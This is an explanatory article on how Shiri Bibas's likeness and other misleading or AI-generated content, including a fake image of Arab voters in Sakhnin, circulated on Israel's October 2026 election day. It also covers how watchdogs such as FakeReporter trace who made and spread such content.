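# The use of Shiri Bibas's image in election-day content in Israel, October 2026

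## Who was Shiri Bibas, and what election was held in October 2026?

Shiri Bibas was an Israeli woman who died in captivity in the Gaza Strip after Palestinian militants abducted her and her two small sons from their home in Kibbutz Nir Oz on 7 October 2023. A video of the abduction made her one of the best-known victims of that day's attacks, which began the Gaza war. On 27 October 2026 Israel held its first general election since the attacks. The next day, the disinformation watchdog FakeReporter published a study of misleading election-day content. *תורים שלא היו, פתקים שלא הושחתו* (קאהאן, 2026), a report for the Israeli news site ynet, listed the use of her likeness among the study's findings.

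### The Bibas family

Shiri Bibas was 32 and lived in Nir Oz, a kibbutz near the Gaza border, with her husband Yarden, 34, and their sons Ariel, four, and Kfir, nine months. The family held Israeli, Argentine and German citizenship. On the morning of the attack they shut themselves in their safe room, and Yarden texted his sister, Ofri Bibas Levy, as the fighting came nearer. At about 9:45 a.m. he wrote, "They're in." Militants seized him after he left the room, reportedly to draw them away from his wife and children. A different group took Shiri and the boys later that day. Her parents, Yossi and Margit Silberman, died in the attack.

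Hamas held Yarden. Israel says that the "Lords of the Desert", a criminal gang from the Gazan city of Khan Younis, abducted Shiri and the children. The Mujahideen Brigades, an armed faction smaller than Hamas, reportedly held them afterwards.

Many Israelis expected their release during the truce of late November 2023, when Hamas freed women and children in exchange for Palestinian prisoners, but they were not freed. On 29 November the armed wing of Hamas announced that all three were dead. Israel said the announcement was unverified and might be psychological warfare. A day later Hamas offered to hand over Yarden alive along with the three bodies. Israel refused, insisting that Hamas release the living female hostages first. Hamas also filmed Yarden breaking down at the news and criticising Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

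Yarden came home on 1 February 2025, after 484 days, under a ceasefire that began in January. On 20 February Hamas handed over four coffins, which it said held the remains of Shiri, Ariel, Kfir and an older hostage from Nir Oz, Oded Lifshitz. DNA tests in Israel identified the boys and Lifshitz, but the fourth body was not that of Shiri or any other Israeli hostage. Netanyahu accused Hamas of breaking the ceasefire agreement. Hamas said that Israeli bombing might have mixed up the remains, and asked Israel to return the body of the Palestinian woman who had been in the coffin. It delivered another body the next day, which DNA tests confirmed was Shiri's. On 26 February the family buried her and her sons in a single casket, beside her parents, in a cemetery near Nir Oz.

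How the three died is in dispute. Hamas says that an Israeli airstrike killed them. Israel says that their captors murdered them in November 2023 and mutilated the bodies to imitate bombing injuries. The army spokesman Daniel Hagari said that the killers of the two boys used "their bare hands" and then tried to cover up the killings. Israel bases its account on forensic examination of the remains. Its forensics chief reported no evidence that Shiri had died in an explosion, which counts directly against the Hamas account. The Israeli claims about the method of killing and the mutilation are harder for outsiders to assess, because Israel has shared its evidence with foreign governments but has not published it. Hamas calls the Israeli version "baseless lies" and has published no evidence for its own.

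### The image and the colour orange

Footage of both abductions spread online. One video shows Yarden on a motorcycle among his captors, bleeding from the head. In the other, Shiri looks terrified as she holds both red-haired boys, surrounded by armed men. A still from the second video became one of the defining pictures of the hostage crisis. The boys were two of the youngest captives, and for sixteen months the public had no confirmation of what had happened to them and their mother.

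Campaigners adopted orange as their colour because of the boys' hair. In December 2023 Israeli embassies and consulates lit their buildings in orange or displayed pictures of the family. The next month hundreds of people, many in orange, gathered at the plaza in Tel Aviv known as Hostages Square to mark Kfir's first birthday, and President Isaac Herzog spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos with Kfir's photograph beside him. An artist made a sculpture of the abduction. On the day of the funeral the Empire State Building and the Brandenburg Gate were lit orange, and thousands of Israelis lined the route of the procession. Argentina had already declared two days of national mourning. In April 2025 the Academy of the Hebrew Language renamed an orange butterfly after Ariel.

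By early 2025, opponents of the Israeli government, its supporters and Hamas had all made political use of the Bibas family's story. In August 2024 a protester outside Herzog's private residence re-enacted the still from the video and used a cardboard sign to ask where the family was. Hamas set the coffins in front of a poster that showed Netanyahu as a vampire, with the faces of the dead hostages superimposed, and blamed him for their deaths. During funeral coverage on Channel 14, a broadcaster that supports Netanyahu, an interviewee connected the orange balloons and shirts with Gush Katif, the bloc of Gaza settlements that Israel evacuated in 2005. Orange had been the colour of the settlers' protest. Keti Shitrit, a lawmaker from Netanyahu's Likud party, drew the same parallel on a panel show. Netanyahu himself spoke in public about the children's injuries, and Ofri Bibas Levy rebuked him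 for it the day before the funeral. Shiri Bibas's likeness alone is therefore poor evidence of which camp produced a piece of election content.

### The election of 27 October 2026

Israelis elect the 120 members of their parliament, the Knesset, from party lists in a single nationwide vote. A list needs 3.25 per cent of the vote to enter, and a majority is 61 seats. No party comes near that figure alone, so the outcome depends on how many seats each bloc of parties wins.

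Netanyahu, prime minister since the end of 2022 and for many years before that, led Likud and a camp of religious and far-right parties. His main challenger was Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief of staff who had joined the emergency war cabinet after 7 October and left the government with his allies in June 2024. Eisenkot's new party, Yashar, had overtaken the party of Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister who had formed a joint list, Together, with the opposition leader Yair Lapid. In September Eisenkot, Bennett, Lapid, Avigdor Lieberman and Yair Golan signed a pledge not to attack one another during the campaign.

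The two camps were divided over the 7 October attacks. Eisenkot and his partners promised a state commission of inquiry into the attacks, along with military conscription for ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) men and a term limit for prime ministers. Likud campaigned on security and on more military pressure against Hamas and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. The hostage issue had already strained Netanyahu's coalition. Otzma Yehudit, Itamar Ben-Gvir's far-right party, left the government in January 2025 in protest at the ceasefire agreement that brought Yarden Bibas home and returned the bodies of his wife and sons. The party rejoined in March, after the ceasefire had collapsed.

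Turnout reached 78 per cent, the highest in over a quarter of a century, according to PBS News' *Israelis await final election results as Netanyahu rivals weigh joining forces* (2026). It rose especially in Arab communities. Exit polls on election night showed the blocs deadlocked, and Netanyahu and Eisenkot both claimed the right to govern. Reuters' *Netanyahu, Eisenkot stake rival claims to lead Israel after deadlocked vote* (Lubell, Bayer and Uriel-Beeri, 2026) reported that Netanyahu called for a right-wing government, while Eisenkot said voters had rejected the prime minister. The final results came out on 4 November.

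| Party | Leader | Vote (%) | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Netanyahu's camp** | | | **53** |
| Likud | Benjamin Netanyahu | 20.51 | 27 |
| Otzma Yehudit | Itamar Ben-Gvir | 5.74 | 7 |
| United Torah Judaism (Haredi) | Ya'akov Asher | 5.49 | 7 |
| Shas (Haredi) | Aryeh Deri | 5.26 | 6 |
| Religious Zionism–Zehut | Bezalel Smotrich | 5.11 | 6 |
| **Opposition, without the Arab parties** | | | **48** |
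| Yashar | Gadi Eisenkot | 16.05 | 21 |
| Together | Naftali Bennett | 9.35 | 12 |
| The Democrats | Yair Golan | 6.44 | 8 |
| Yisrael Beiteinu | Avigdor Lieberman | 5.93 | 7 |
| **Arab parties** | | | **19** |
| Joint List | Yousef Jabareen | 8.80 | 11 |
| Ra'am | Mansour Abbas | 5.93 | 8 |

Netanyahu's camp lost 11 seats and its majority, but still finished ahead of the opposition's Jewish-led parties. This result helps explain why Scheer, Ayyub and Obeid (2026) judged, in *Netanyahu survives another day with unexpectedly clear backing of Israeli Jews*, that he would probably stay in office at least as a caretaker. Neither side had a majority without the Arab parties, which won nine more seats than in 2022.

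On 28 October, before the count was complete, Likud declared that Arab parties had "stolen" the election and demanded an investigation into bribery, intimidation and double voting in Arab communities. It published no proof of systematic fraud. Dean Livne, director of the Central Elections Committee, which runs national elections, saw no likelihood that fraud had affected the outcome. The committee's chair, Supreme Court justice Noam Sohlberg, instructed the Shin Bet security service to look into Likud's separate allegation that Turkey and Qatar had funded efforts to bring out voters. Both countries denied it.

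Herzog gave Eisenkot the first chance to form a government. Azulay (2026), in *After meeting Netanyahu, Herzog to task Eisenkot with forming government*, counted recommendations from 67 lawmakers, which equals the 48 seats of his partners plus the 19 of the Arab parties. His position was weaker than that total suggests, because the Arab parties' recommendation did not commit them to joining his coalition, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gadi Eisenkot receives Knessset mandate from President Isaac Herzog*. Eisenkot had 28 days from 8 November (Ettinger, 2026, *Israel's political showdown begins*), which gives him until about 6 December.

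By 26 November, Eisenkot had an agreement with Golan and hoped to finish talks with Bennett within two days, while United Torah Judaism waited for a ruling from one of its rabbis, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Формирование коалиции* (2026). Bennett wanted a unity government. Adding the two Haredi parties to Eisenkot's 48 seats would produce a bare majority of 61, but his camp had campaigned on drafting their voters into the army. The Irish Times' *Will Netanyahu be forced from power?* (2026) listed his other choices as a fragile minority government, an uneasy unity deal or a fresh election. Netanyahu was still caretaker prime minister in late November.

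### FakeReporter

FakeReporter, the group behind the election-day study, grew out of the 2020 street protests against Netanyahu. According to New Israel Fund's *Learnings from our event with Fake Reporter*, a far-right mob attacked the activist Achiya Schatz while he was live-streaming a demonstration. When he and others reported the assault, the police asked for their hard drives, although anyone could watch the footage online. Schatz concluded that the police could not cope with digital threats. He and other activists started FakeReporter as a joint venture of Mehazkim, Active Info and Citizens' HQ, all funded by the New Israel Fund, a charity that supports civil-rights groups in Israel. The fund then provided seed money to make FakeReporter a separate charity.

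Anyone can report a suspicious post or account to the group. Volunteers and staff sort and investigate the reports, then pass their findings to journalists, security agencies, lawmakers and the platforms. In its first two years, the group had five professional staff and a few dozen volunteers. By 2023 it had 15 full-time staff and more than 3,000 volunteers. Much of its early work concerned people harassed online for speaking out against corruption, according to Michigan Public's *Is it true or not?* (2023). The Gaza war shifted its focus to authenticating images and videos, the skill most relevant to a disputed likeness.

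Schatz was its chief executive for a long time. All Israel News' *Watchdog warns foreign-run social media accounts seek to influence Israeli election* names Nir Rozen as chief executive, and Reuters Institute's *Meet the Israeli watchdog tracking conspiracy theories, AI bots and online manipulation* refers to Schatz as co-founder.

The group's impartiality is open to question because its people and money come largely from one side of Israeli politics. Schatz had been communications director of Breaking the Silence, an organisation that publishes soldiers' testimony critical of the army's conduct in the occupied territories. His co-founder Ori Kol also founded Mehazkim, which Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The basis for democratic discourse in the age of social media* calls Israel's largest "liberal-leaning" media project and digital movement. According to Sigrid Rausing Trust's *FakeReporter*,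 even a second funder's grant passes through the New Israel Fund. Several of the group's prominent domestic investigations have embarrassed the government or the right. It exposed an influence campaign by the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs and, in 2026, a bot network promoting Ben-Gvir, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) mentions.

FakeReporter presents itself as a civil effort by researchers, activists and open-source intelligence specialists, and its record is not one-sided. It has exposed Iranian operations against Israelis. During the war it debunked a claim that Israel had faked the deaths of its own civilians at the Nova music festival, as well as footage falsely said to show Israeli children in cages in Gaza. Its political ties give more reason to doubt its choice of cases than its verdict on a particular image, because other investigators can check that verdict against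 the original post.

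## What did FakeReporter find about her image and other election-day content?

Almost nothing is known about the item in FakeReporter's study that concerns Shiri Bibas's image. ynet mentions it in the subheading and opening paragraph of its account, both times only as "use of the likeness of the late Shiri Bibas".

### The Bibas item

The Hebrew noun in that phrase, *dmut*, can mean a person's figure, image or character. It could refer to a family photograph, the still from the abduction video, a drawing, a synthetic video in which she seems to speak, or an account with her face as its profile picture. The wording doesn't establish what form the content took or whether anyone used AI to make it.

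The article's opening paragraph lists three findings: AI images that Prime Minister Netanyahu distributed, the use of Bibas's likeness, and network infrastructure linked to Iran. The separate listing weakly suggests that the Bibas item was not one of the images Netanyahu shared. It is poor evidence of how the Bibas content was made, because a deepfake of a dead hostage would probably have been listed separately too. The item's position next to the Iranian one does not show that the two are connected.

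It is also unknown what words went with her image, what the message to voters was, who first posted it, who passed it on, which platform it appeared on, how many views it got and whether anyone took it down. According to ynet, politicians, influencers and media outlets spread the misleading posts, and the false campaigns aimed to sway opinion, intimidate voters and undermine trust in the results. Both statements describe the study as a whole, so they do not show which of these groups spread the Bibas item or which of these aims it served.

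It would be unsafe to infer who made the content from who stood to gain. In *לא רק דיפ־פייק*, an article for the Israeli science site Hayadan, Avi Blizovsky (2026) warned against attributing videos that discourage voting to Likud or any other party merely because low turnout might help it. There is even less basis for such an inference in the Bibas case, because the message is unknown and rival camps had already used the family's story.

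A real photograph of Shiri Bibas could also have misled people if it was shared with a false caption, an invented quotation or a suggestion that her family backed a party. Netanyahu shared a photograph in a misleading context on election day. It showed Ahmad Tibi, a Joint List lawmaker, standing beside a bus. Netanyahu's post linked the bus to the transport of voters and cited reports of long queues in Arab towns. Tibi had posted the photograph himself days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Joint List Says Netanyahu Used AI-Generated Image to Portray Arab Turnout* (2026), which relays a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu. The photograph therefore could not show voters travelling on election day.

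Proof that someone had used AI would not show whether the content was deceptive either. Blizovsky cites a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, an American group that tracks political advertising, of at least 164 AI-made or AI-enhanced advertisements before the 2026 US midterms, but notes that it does not always separate deceptive fakes from routine retouching, backgrounds and animation. An AI tool could have sharpened or animated a real photograph of Shiri Bibas without making her appear to say something she never said, or it could have invented a scene that never took place.

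An investigator would need the original post to tell these possibilities apart. A match with one of the many published pictures of her would point to reuse or editing, and the earliest upload would help to distinguish the maker from later sharers. Odd details in the picture would not be enough. Blizovsky writes that strange fingers, badly synchronised lips or a metallic voice are not a scientific test, because ordinary editing, compression and poor recording can produce similar flaws, and AI tools keep improving.

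### The crowd in Sakhnin

Much more is known about an image of Arab voters. On 27 October Channel 14 reported "unusual crowding" at polling stations in Arab communities, and Netanyahu shared the report on X. The accompanying image appeared to show masses of voters at a polling station in Sakhnin, an Arab city in northern Israel. FakeReporter's researchers concluded that it was entirely AI-generated. Governing coalition lawmakers, including Almog Cohen, and media figures such as Yinon Magal amplified the post. That post alone drew more than two million views, according to ynet, which does not say how the researchers reached their conclusion.

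The Joint List had already accused Netanyahu of sharing a fake image while people were still voting. Middle East Monitor's *Arab alliance accuses Netanyahu of using fake image to exaggerate voter turnout* (2026) appeared at 4:47 p.m. Israeli time, more than five hours before the polls closed. Haberler's *Ortak Liste, Netanyahu'yu yapay zekayla üretilmiş sahte görsel paylaşmakla suçladı* (2026) reported the accusation in Turkish about 20 minutes later. The Joint List was a rival with an obvious interest in making the accusation, so these reports add little to FakeReporter's verdict.

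On 29 October, Sky News Arabia's *نتنياهو يستخدم "صورا مزيفة" للتحذير من إقبال الناخبين العرب* (2026) reported that a BBC investigation had found Netanyahu using "fake" images to warn of heavy voting for Arab parties. The BBC does not share FakeReporter's ties to one side of Israeli politics. If it tested the picture itself, its finding is the best available support for FakeReporter's, but if it relied on FakeReporter, it adds no independent evidence.

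Reports differ on where the crowd was said to be. EconoTimes, again following Anadolu, reported that Netanyahu had said it was outside a polling station in Rahat, a city in the south. He may have shared two different images, the same image may have circulated with two captions, or one report may have the wrong town. Sakhnin has better support as the location, because ynet places the Channel 14 image there and Sky News Arabia lists the town among its article's keywords. Both outlets also write of fake or AI "images" in the plural, so there may have been a second picture. The figure of two million views refers to the Sakhnin post.

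The image accompanied a claim that was partly true. Tibi said that day that Arab turnout was above past levels, but that Jewish towns were still voting at a much higher rate. In a post that ynet reproduces, Netanyahu told followers that the future of "our Jewish state" was at stake, that Arab turnout was higher than usual and that right-wing voters were staying away. He urged them to vote Likud and bring as many people as possible. Tibi's comparison covers Jewish towns in general, so it does not directly test the claim about right-wing voters.

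FakeReporter and the Joint List saw different dangers in the picture. ynet describes an orchestrated scare campaign that presented Arab turnout as a threat, under the heading "The Arabs are flocking". The heading recalls Netanyahu's 2015 election-day video, in which he warned that Arab voters were going to the polls in droves. The Joint List argued that an exaggerated crowd could persuade some people that Arab participation was already high enough and that they need not vote. Netanyahu's words fit a scare campaign better, because he was addressing Likud's potential voters, but the picture could still have had the effect the Joint List described without his intending it.

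The reported facts don't establish that this was "orchestrated". A broadcaster published a report, the prime minister shared it and his allies amplified it, which political allies often do without a joint plan. It is also unknown who generated the image, whether Channel 14 commissioned it or got it from someone else, and whether Netanyahu knew it was fake. EconoTimes printed no reply from Channel 14 or Netanyahu.

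Channel 14's record makes a careless or partisan report plausible. The Seventh Eye, an Israeli media-monitoring site, found hundreds of instances of false and illegitimate election narratives on five television channels in June and July 2026. More than half were on Channel 14, including the most severe ones. The analysis ended about three months before the vote, so it describes the channel's habits but doesn't show whether this image was genuine.

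### False reports that did not depend on AI

Most of the other cases ynet describes are ordinary false reports. An anonymous Telegram channel called "Israel News Uncensored", with 123,000 followers, claimed that senior figures in the Arab party Ra'am had brought a truck carrying 8 million shekels in cash to hand to voters in envelopes. FakeReporter found no basis for the story. Likud made a similar bribery allegation the next day, but that does not show that the party relied on the rumour.

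An account on X revived a debunked claim that Sheikh Mowafaq Tarif, the spiritual leader of Israel's Druze religious minority, had instructed his community to vote for Likud. The claim distorted an old message in which Tarif thanked Netanyahu for helping the Druze in Syria.

Netanyahu shared a second Channel 14 report, which alleged that someone had damaged the ballot slips of right-wing parties. Israelis vote by putting a printed party slip into an envelope, so a shortage of usable slips could in principle reduce a party's vote. The post, which drew hundreds of thousands of views, included a photograph of a crumpled slip and urged the public to check that theirs were intact.

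The Central Elections Committee quickly responded that a comprehensive check had found no evidence of systematic damage and that staff were dealing with isolated incidents immediately. This rebuts the allegation of sabotage but allows for the possibility of a few damaged slips, so ynet's headline, which refers to slips that "were not spoiled", is stronger than the committee's statement. The crumpled slip in the photograph may well have been real, but it could not show who had damaged it or whether the problem was widespread.

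Claims about Arab turnout continued after the polls closed. In a post on 28 October, FakeReporter warned that government supporters had been calling turnout at some polling stations in Arab towns "illogical" since the previous day and treating it as a sign of fraud, bribery or foreign interference. FakeReporter called the claims unfounded and named Yair Netanyahu, the prime minister's son, as one of the biggest spreaders. Achiya Schatz, the group's co-founder, had already described false stories about Arab citizens as among the most widely shared of the campaign, according to Newsroom America.

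In reporting the Iranian finding, ynet writes of "suspicion" of Iranian interference in its subheading and of network infrastructure "linked to Iran" in its opening paragraph. Neither phrase establishes that the Iranian state directed the activity. "Infrastructure" could mean accounts, websites or servers, and it is unknown what this network posted on election day. Other influence networks were also active during the campaign.

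| Item | Who spread it | How it misled | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd at a Sakhnin polling station | Channel 14, Netanyahu, coalition lawmakers | AI-generated image | Over 2 million |
| Damaged right-wing ballot slips | Channel 14, Netanyahu | Claim of sabotage, with a photograph of one crumpled slip | Hundreds of thousands |
| Cash truck for Ra'am voters | Anonymous Telegram channel | Invented story | Not given |
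| Sheikh Tarif's support for Likud | Account on X | Old message with a changed meaning | Not given |
| Shiri Bibas's likeness | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Iran-linked network | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### How far the content reached

According to FakeReporter, the misleading content received more than three million views in total. The Sakhnin post accounts for about two-thirds of that, based on the rounded figures. Both figures are minimums, so the true share could be anywhere from half, if the total was close to four million, to more than nine-tenths, if the post's views were close to three million.

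The same arithmetic gives a rough upper limit on views of the Bibas content. Subtracting the Sakhnin post from the total leaves about one million views, and subtracting the ballot post, which had at least 200,000, leaves about 800,000 for everything else in the study. If the total was just under four million, the remainder could be as high as 1.8 million. These limits apply only if FakeReporter included the Bibas item in its total. The remainder also covers the cash truck, the Tarif claim and any other posts in the count. The Bibas item almost certainly had a smaller measured audience than the Sakhnin image.

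Views are a weak measure of influence. Platforms count each time a post is displayed, so one person can generate several views, and the total can include foreigners, children, journalists and people who opened a post to mock it. FakeReporter published the day after the vote, so some of the views may have come after the polls closed. View counts on X also exclude people who saw the Sakhnin picture on television or received a screenshot in a private chat, and they would exclude people who saw a picture of Shiri Bibas that spread mainly through messaging groups.

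Blizovsky separates four things that reports about AI in elections often conflate: the technical ability to make a fake, documented use of AI, coordinated distribution, and a proven effect on voters. His example is a 2024 robocall in New Hampshire, in which thousands of voters heard an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice telling them to skip the primary and save their vote for the general election. The use of AI and its purpose were clear, but the number of calls does not show how many people stayed home because of them. The use of AI in the Sakhnin image is likewise documented, but its effect is unproven. The seats that Netanyahu's camp lost do not show that the image failed, because nobody knows how the camp would have done without it.

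The total also depends on which posts FakeReporter chose to count. Tips from the public are not a random sample of what Israelis saw, so the three million figure covers only the cases it collected, and the reach of all misleading content that day may have been far higher. Every domestic case that ynet describes in detail either helped Likud or cast suspicion on Arab parties and voters. The right may have produced more of the false content, or FakeReporter and its supporters may have been quicker to notice false content from the right, so the pattern cannot show which side used Shiri Bibas's likeness.

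## Who was making and spreading such content during the campaign?

Political parties, private individuals, covert Israeli networks and foreign influence networks all published AI-generated or deceptive content during the campaign. The cases described here do not show who made the content that used Shiri Bibas's image, but they show who was active and how much evidence is needed to identify who made such content.

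### How investigators trace anonymous content

Investigators usually start by looking for the earliest copy of a post. A reverse image search with Google Lens or TinEye can find older versions of a picture or of a still frame from a video. Searching for an unusual phrase in quotation marks can show when a text first appeared. Blizovsky recommends these checks partly because a genuine video may be shared without its context or with a false soundtrack. The oldest copy a search finds is not always the original, since search engines don't cover private chats or deleted posts.

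The next step is to examine the account behind that copy. Most real people leave a varied history online, so an account that opened recently or posts on a single subject attracts suspicion. Old accounts can also link separate operations. INSS's *Iranian Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference During the Swords of Iron War*, a 2024 study from a Tel Aviv security think tank, describes an X account that spread police officers' details during an influence operation in March 2023 and reappeared that December in a separate operation about the war. Before the 2026 election, Israel's public broadcaster Kan also found renewed activity by foreign-linked bot networks that had been active on 7 October 2023, according to Israel National News' *Political interference* (2026).

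Shared phone numbers, email addresses and payment details can link accounts that otherwise seem unconnected. They are stronger evidence than similar wording, because unrelated people often repeat the same slogan but rarely use the same phone number.

In August 2026, FakeReporter identified about 90 accounts that had published 327 posts against Ofer Winter, a reserve brigadier general who led a new right-wing party, People of Israel. The news site Arutz Sheva reported that 175 of the posts appeared within one hour. This timing makes coordination very likely, but it does not show who organised the posts.

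A watermark or a platform's label can show that someone used an AI tool. Detection software is less reliable. Blizovsky notes that it both misses AI-generated content and flags authentic content, especially after compression, translation or editing. Even a correct result identifies a type of tool but not who used it.

The platforms hold some of the best evidence, such as login records, and outsiders rarely see it. Attribution is most convincing when organisations with different data reach the same conclusion. Recorded Future (2024), an American cybersecurity company, described such a case, a network it calls Emerald Divide. Microsoft attributed the activity to a group it considered a likely Iranian state actor, and the Shin Bet attributed specific accounts to Iranian state operations.

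Most investigations of the 2026 campaign had less evidence. Blizovsky writes that follower patterns, timing and similar messages can support a suspicion that a network is organised, but don't prove who ordered or paid for it. Even steady support for one candidate doesn't prove that the candidate or party ran the accounts.

### Why a sharer may not be the maker

In the summer of 2026, an X account under the name "Daniel Omer" posted a picture of Netanyahu and his wife Sara surrounded by menacing soldiers. The caption said they would end like the Ceausescus, the Romanian dictator and his wife, whom soldiers shot in 1989. Netanyahu's supporters circulated the post widely as proof of incitement against him. FakeReporter concluded that the account appeared to belong to an Iranian influence operation (Ifrah, 2026, *Israel unprepared for foreign interference in election campaign, experts warn*).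 People who saw the post could have attributed it to Netanyahu's own camp, because his supporters were sharing it, or to his Israeli opponents, because it threatened him.

People who share a post often do not know where it came from. *Fake Israelis, real danger* (Feuer, 2026) describes a Facebook account that a foreign influence network ran under the name "Rebecca Elia", a fictitious 34-year-old from Tel Aviv. The account's furious posts against the government drew hundreds of likes and shares, and it had 45 friends in common with Feuer, including journalists and academics.

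Foreign operators can also run the groups where supporters gather. Naama Lazimi, a lawmaker from the Democrats, asked FakeReporter to look into a Facebook fan group in her name that had thousands of Israeli members. The investigators found that an Iranian operator posing as an Israeli created and ran the group, according to Ynet's *Foreign-run social media ‘sleeper cells’ trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns*. Real Israeli voters who reposted something from the group would have been spreading Iranian material.

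News outlets can also spread such content. FakeReporter told AFP that nearly a fifth of the disinformation campaigns it had identified included information that Israeli media reported as genuine. Even if a politician or news outlet shared the Bibas item on election day, that would not show who made it.

### Parties and candidates

Parties and candidates were the easiest producers to document because they published under their own names. An Open University project called "This is AI" scanned politicians' and parties' accounts on Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and X. Its staff first looked for a notice from the account's operator, a label from the platform or a watermark. If they found none, detection software analysed the post and people reviewed the result.

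In the first weeks of the count, from 28 July to about mid-August, the project identified AI in 1,097 of 8,611 posts, or 12.7 per cent. Likud politicians published 773 of these, about 70 per cent, according to Calcalist's *1,097 AI posts and counting*. The Democrats published 56, Yisrael Beiteinu 55 and Yashar 38. Four Likud politicians published half of the party's total, led by Ariel Kallner with 179 posts.

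Likud led partly because its primaries were approaching and candidates with small budgets were competing for attention. The ranking is based on the number of AI posts, not the share of each party's posts that used AI, so a party that posted more would tend to rank higher. The figures end more than two months before the vote.

The project recorded anything with an AI component, deceptive or not, including a generated background in an otherwise authentic video. One of Netanyahu's 20 items added threatening AI-made graphics to genuine excerpts from an interview with a man from Gaza. *Inside the world's first 'AI election'* (Kennedy, 2026) describes a more obvious fabrication in Netanyahu's X feed, in which artificial versions of him and President Donald Trump sat side by side, laughing uncontrollably.

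More serious fakes became frequent near the end of the campaign. On 19 October the business newspaper Globes, which ran a weekly column with the project, reported a peak of 35 deepfakes a day on three consecutive days. The August peak of 138 AI items in a day is not comparable, because that count covered every kind of AI use. After the election, Yuval Einhorn wrote in *בחירות ה־AI הראשונות הסתיימו. מה למדנו מהן?* (2026) that the parties and politicians who published more did not always get a bigger response.

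The evidence is very strong on who published these posts but weaker on who produced them, since a party can hire an agency or repost a supporter's work. The project also covered only politicians and parties, so it would have missed an image of Shiri Bibas that appeared only on anonymous accounts.

### Private users

Tomer Bakring, a private creator, made one of the campaign's most popular AI videos by putting Netanyahu's face and figure into a viral clip of the Dominican rapper Bulin 47 performing in Spanish outside a restaurant in Madrid. The Israeli site mako reported that the video drew almost three million views on Bakring's Instagram page alone and that he had no connection to Likud. That is close to the minimum number of views FakeReporter counted for all the misleading content in its election-day study.

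Netanyahu reshared the video on Instagram. A page associated with Likud then posted a clip of him watching it. He joked that he might have performed at a Brazilian president's inauguration, then admitted, "OK, it's AI", and went on to attack his political rivals. Yonatan Shalev, a young candidate from Bennett's party, Together, published his own version.

The evidence on who made and spread the video is good, because its creator published it under his own name and mako traced both the original clip and the later versions. It began as a private joke and quickly became election propaganda. Someone who first saw it on Netanyahu's account could easily have assumed that his campaign had made it.

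FakeReporter documented a deepfake in which Ehud Yaari, a veteran television commentator, appeared to praise Netanyahu, but Blizovsky's account of the case does not identify who made it. Copies received more than 250,000 views, 7,000 likes and 2,000 shares, and many commenters treated the video as real. It could have come from a single supporter, a campaign worker or an influence network, since making such a video no longer requires a studio or actors.

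### Covert domestic networks

FakeReporter's most detailed domestic case involved more than 100 Instagram profiles that posed as ordinary Israelis, many with AI-generated faces. They replied in large numbers to posts about Ben-Gvir and his competitors, repeating one or two slightly reworded messages under each post. When Channel 14 criticised Ben-Gvir, the accounts compared its staff to Netanyahu's "mercenaries". They also called a settlement campaign by Religious Zionism leader Bezalel Smotrich a bluff and posted against Winter.

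The accounts promoted Ben-Gvir while attacking Smotrich, Winter and Channel 14. Someone who saw only the attacks could have mistaken them for the work of the left. A foreign network had tried to divide Ben-Gvir's and Smotrich's parties before the 2022 election. According to The Times of Israel's *'Be suspicious of all the content on your feed'*, dozens of fake Twitter accounts urged Ben-Gvir to end Otzma Yehudit's joint run with Religious Zionism.

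FakeReporter linked the 2026 profiles to Otzma Yehudit through their connections to several genuine accounts in the party's campaign. It also tied them to the office of Ofer Rosenbaum, the campaign manager. *Ben-Gvir’s secret online army?* (Ettinger, 2026) opened by stating that the party "has been running" the operation, attributing this to FakeReporter. The Jerusalem Post's *Itamar Ben-Gvir allegedly linked to bot army attacking his political rivals* was more careful, noting that nobody had admitted or confirmed a direct connection between the consulting firm and the accounts.

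Ben-Gvir's office rejected the allegations and described FakeReporter as part of the "radical left". It also said, without providing evidence, that "an army of foreign money" supported the group's backers. In its statement to The Jerusalem Post, the office did not explain why the profiles were connected to campaign accounts.

The evidence of coordination is strong, and the connections make some link to the campaign plausible, but they do not establish who paid for the network or whether Ben-Gvir knew about it. A contractor or group of supporters could have acted without his approval. It is also unclear who ran the earlier accounts that attacked Winter. Some had previously promoted Ben-Gvir, and The Jerusalem Post's *Fake X accounts targeting People of Israel leader Ofer Winter removed* reported that about 100 of them disappeared from X after FakeReporter's findings. Their removal supports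 the finding that they were fake but does not show who ran them.

On 24 October ynet reported another FakeReporter investigation, into hundreds of accounts that created a false impression of broad support for Noam, Avi Maoz's far-right religious party. Their operators used AI-generated profile pictures, posed as secular Israelis and posted friendly comments within minutes. They also attacked Netanyahu, Smotrich and Ben-Gvir. Noam called the allegations false and baseless.

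The police had their own monitoring unit, Matzpen, which spent six months looking for domestic influence campaigns. On 25 October they announced that it had got two networks removed from X and Facebook. Police powers could give investigators evidence that a charity cannot obtain, but the unit was not mainly trying to find the operators. *Israel Police race to stop election disinformation as voting nears* (Turgeman, 2026) reported that its immediate priority was to stop harmful activity, and that it could disrupt only a small proportion of those involved. The removals are therefore official evidence of improper activity, but they do little to show who was behind it.

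### Foreign networks

FakeReporter attributed most of the disinformation campaigns in Israel to Iranian networks and some to Russia. The evidence that the "Daniel Omer" account was part of an Iranian operation is moderate, because the attribution comes from one organisation and AFP reported only that the account "appeared" to be part of one.

Foreign activity did not favour a single camp. *The Shin Bet Must Confront Russian Political Interference in Israel*, an analysis from the Jerusalem security think tank JISS, describes Russian operatives who impersonated Netanyahu's opponents and called for his removal. On 22 October mako described a report that mapped Iranian activity, the Russian operation Doppelgänger, and Isnad, a network associated with the Muslim Brotherhood. An exiled Egyptian activist founded Isnad, which calls itself a grassroots movement. During Israel's war with Iran in June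 2025, the network circulated doctored pictures of burning buildings to exaggerate the damage in Israel.

The Jerusalem Post's *Investigation* described a search of more than 21,000 posts that found 1,516 anomalies, about 7 per cent, including misinformation, "foreign framing" and unusual account behaviour. Such a large count can make attribution to Iran look firmer than it is, because an Israeli can also spread misinformation or write in an odd style. An anomaly is a reason to look further at an account, but it does not prove that Iran runs it.

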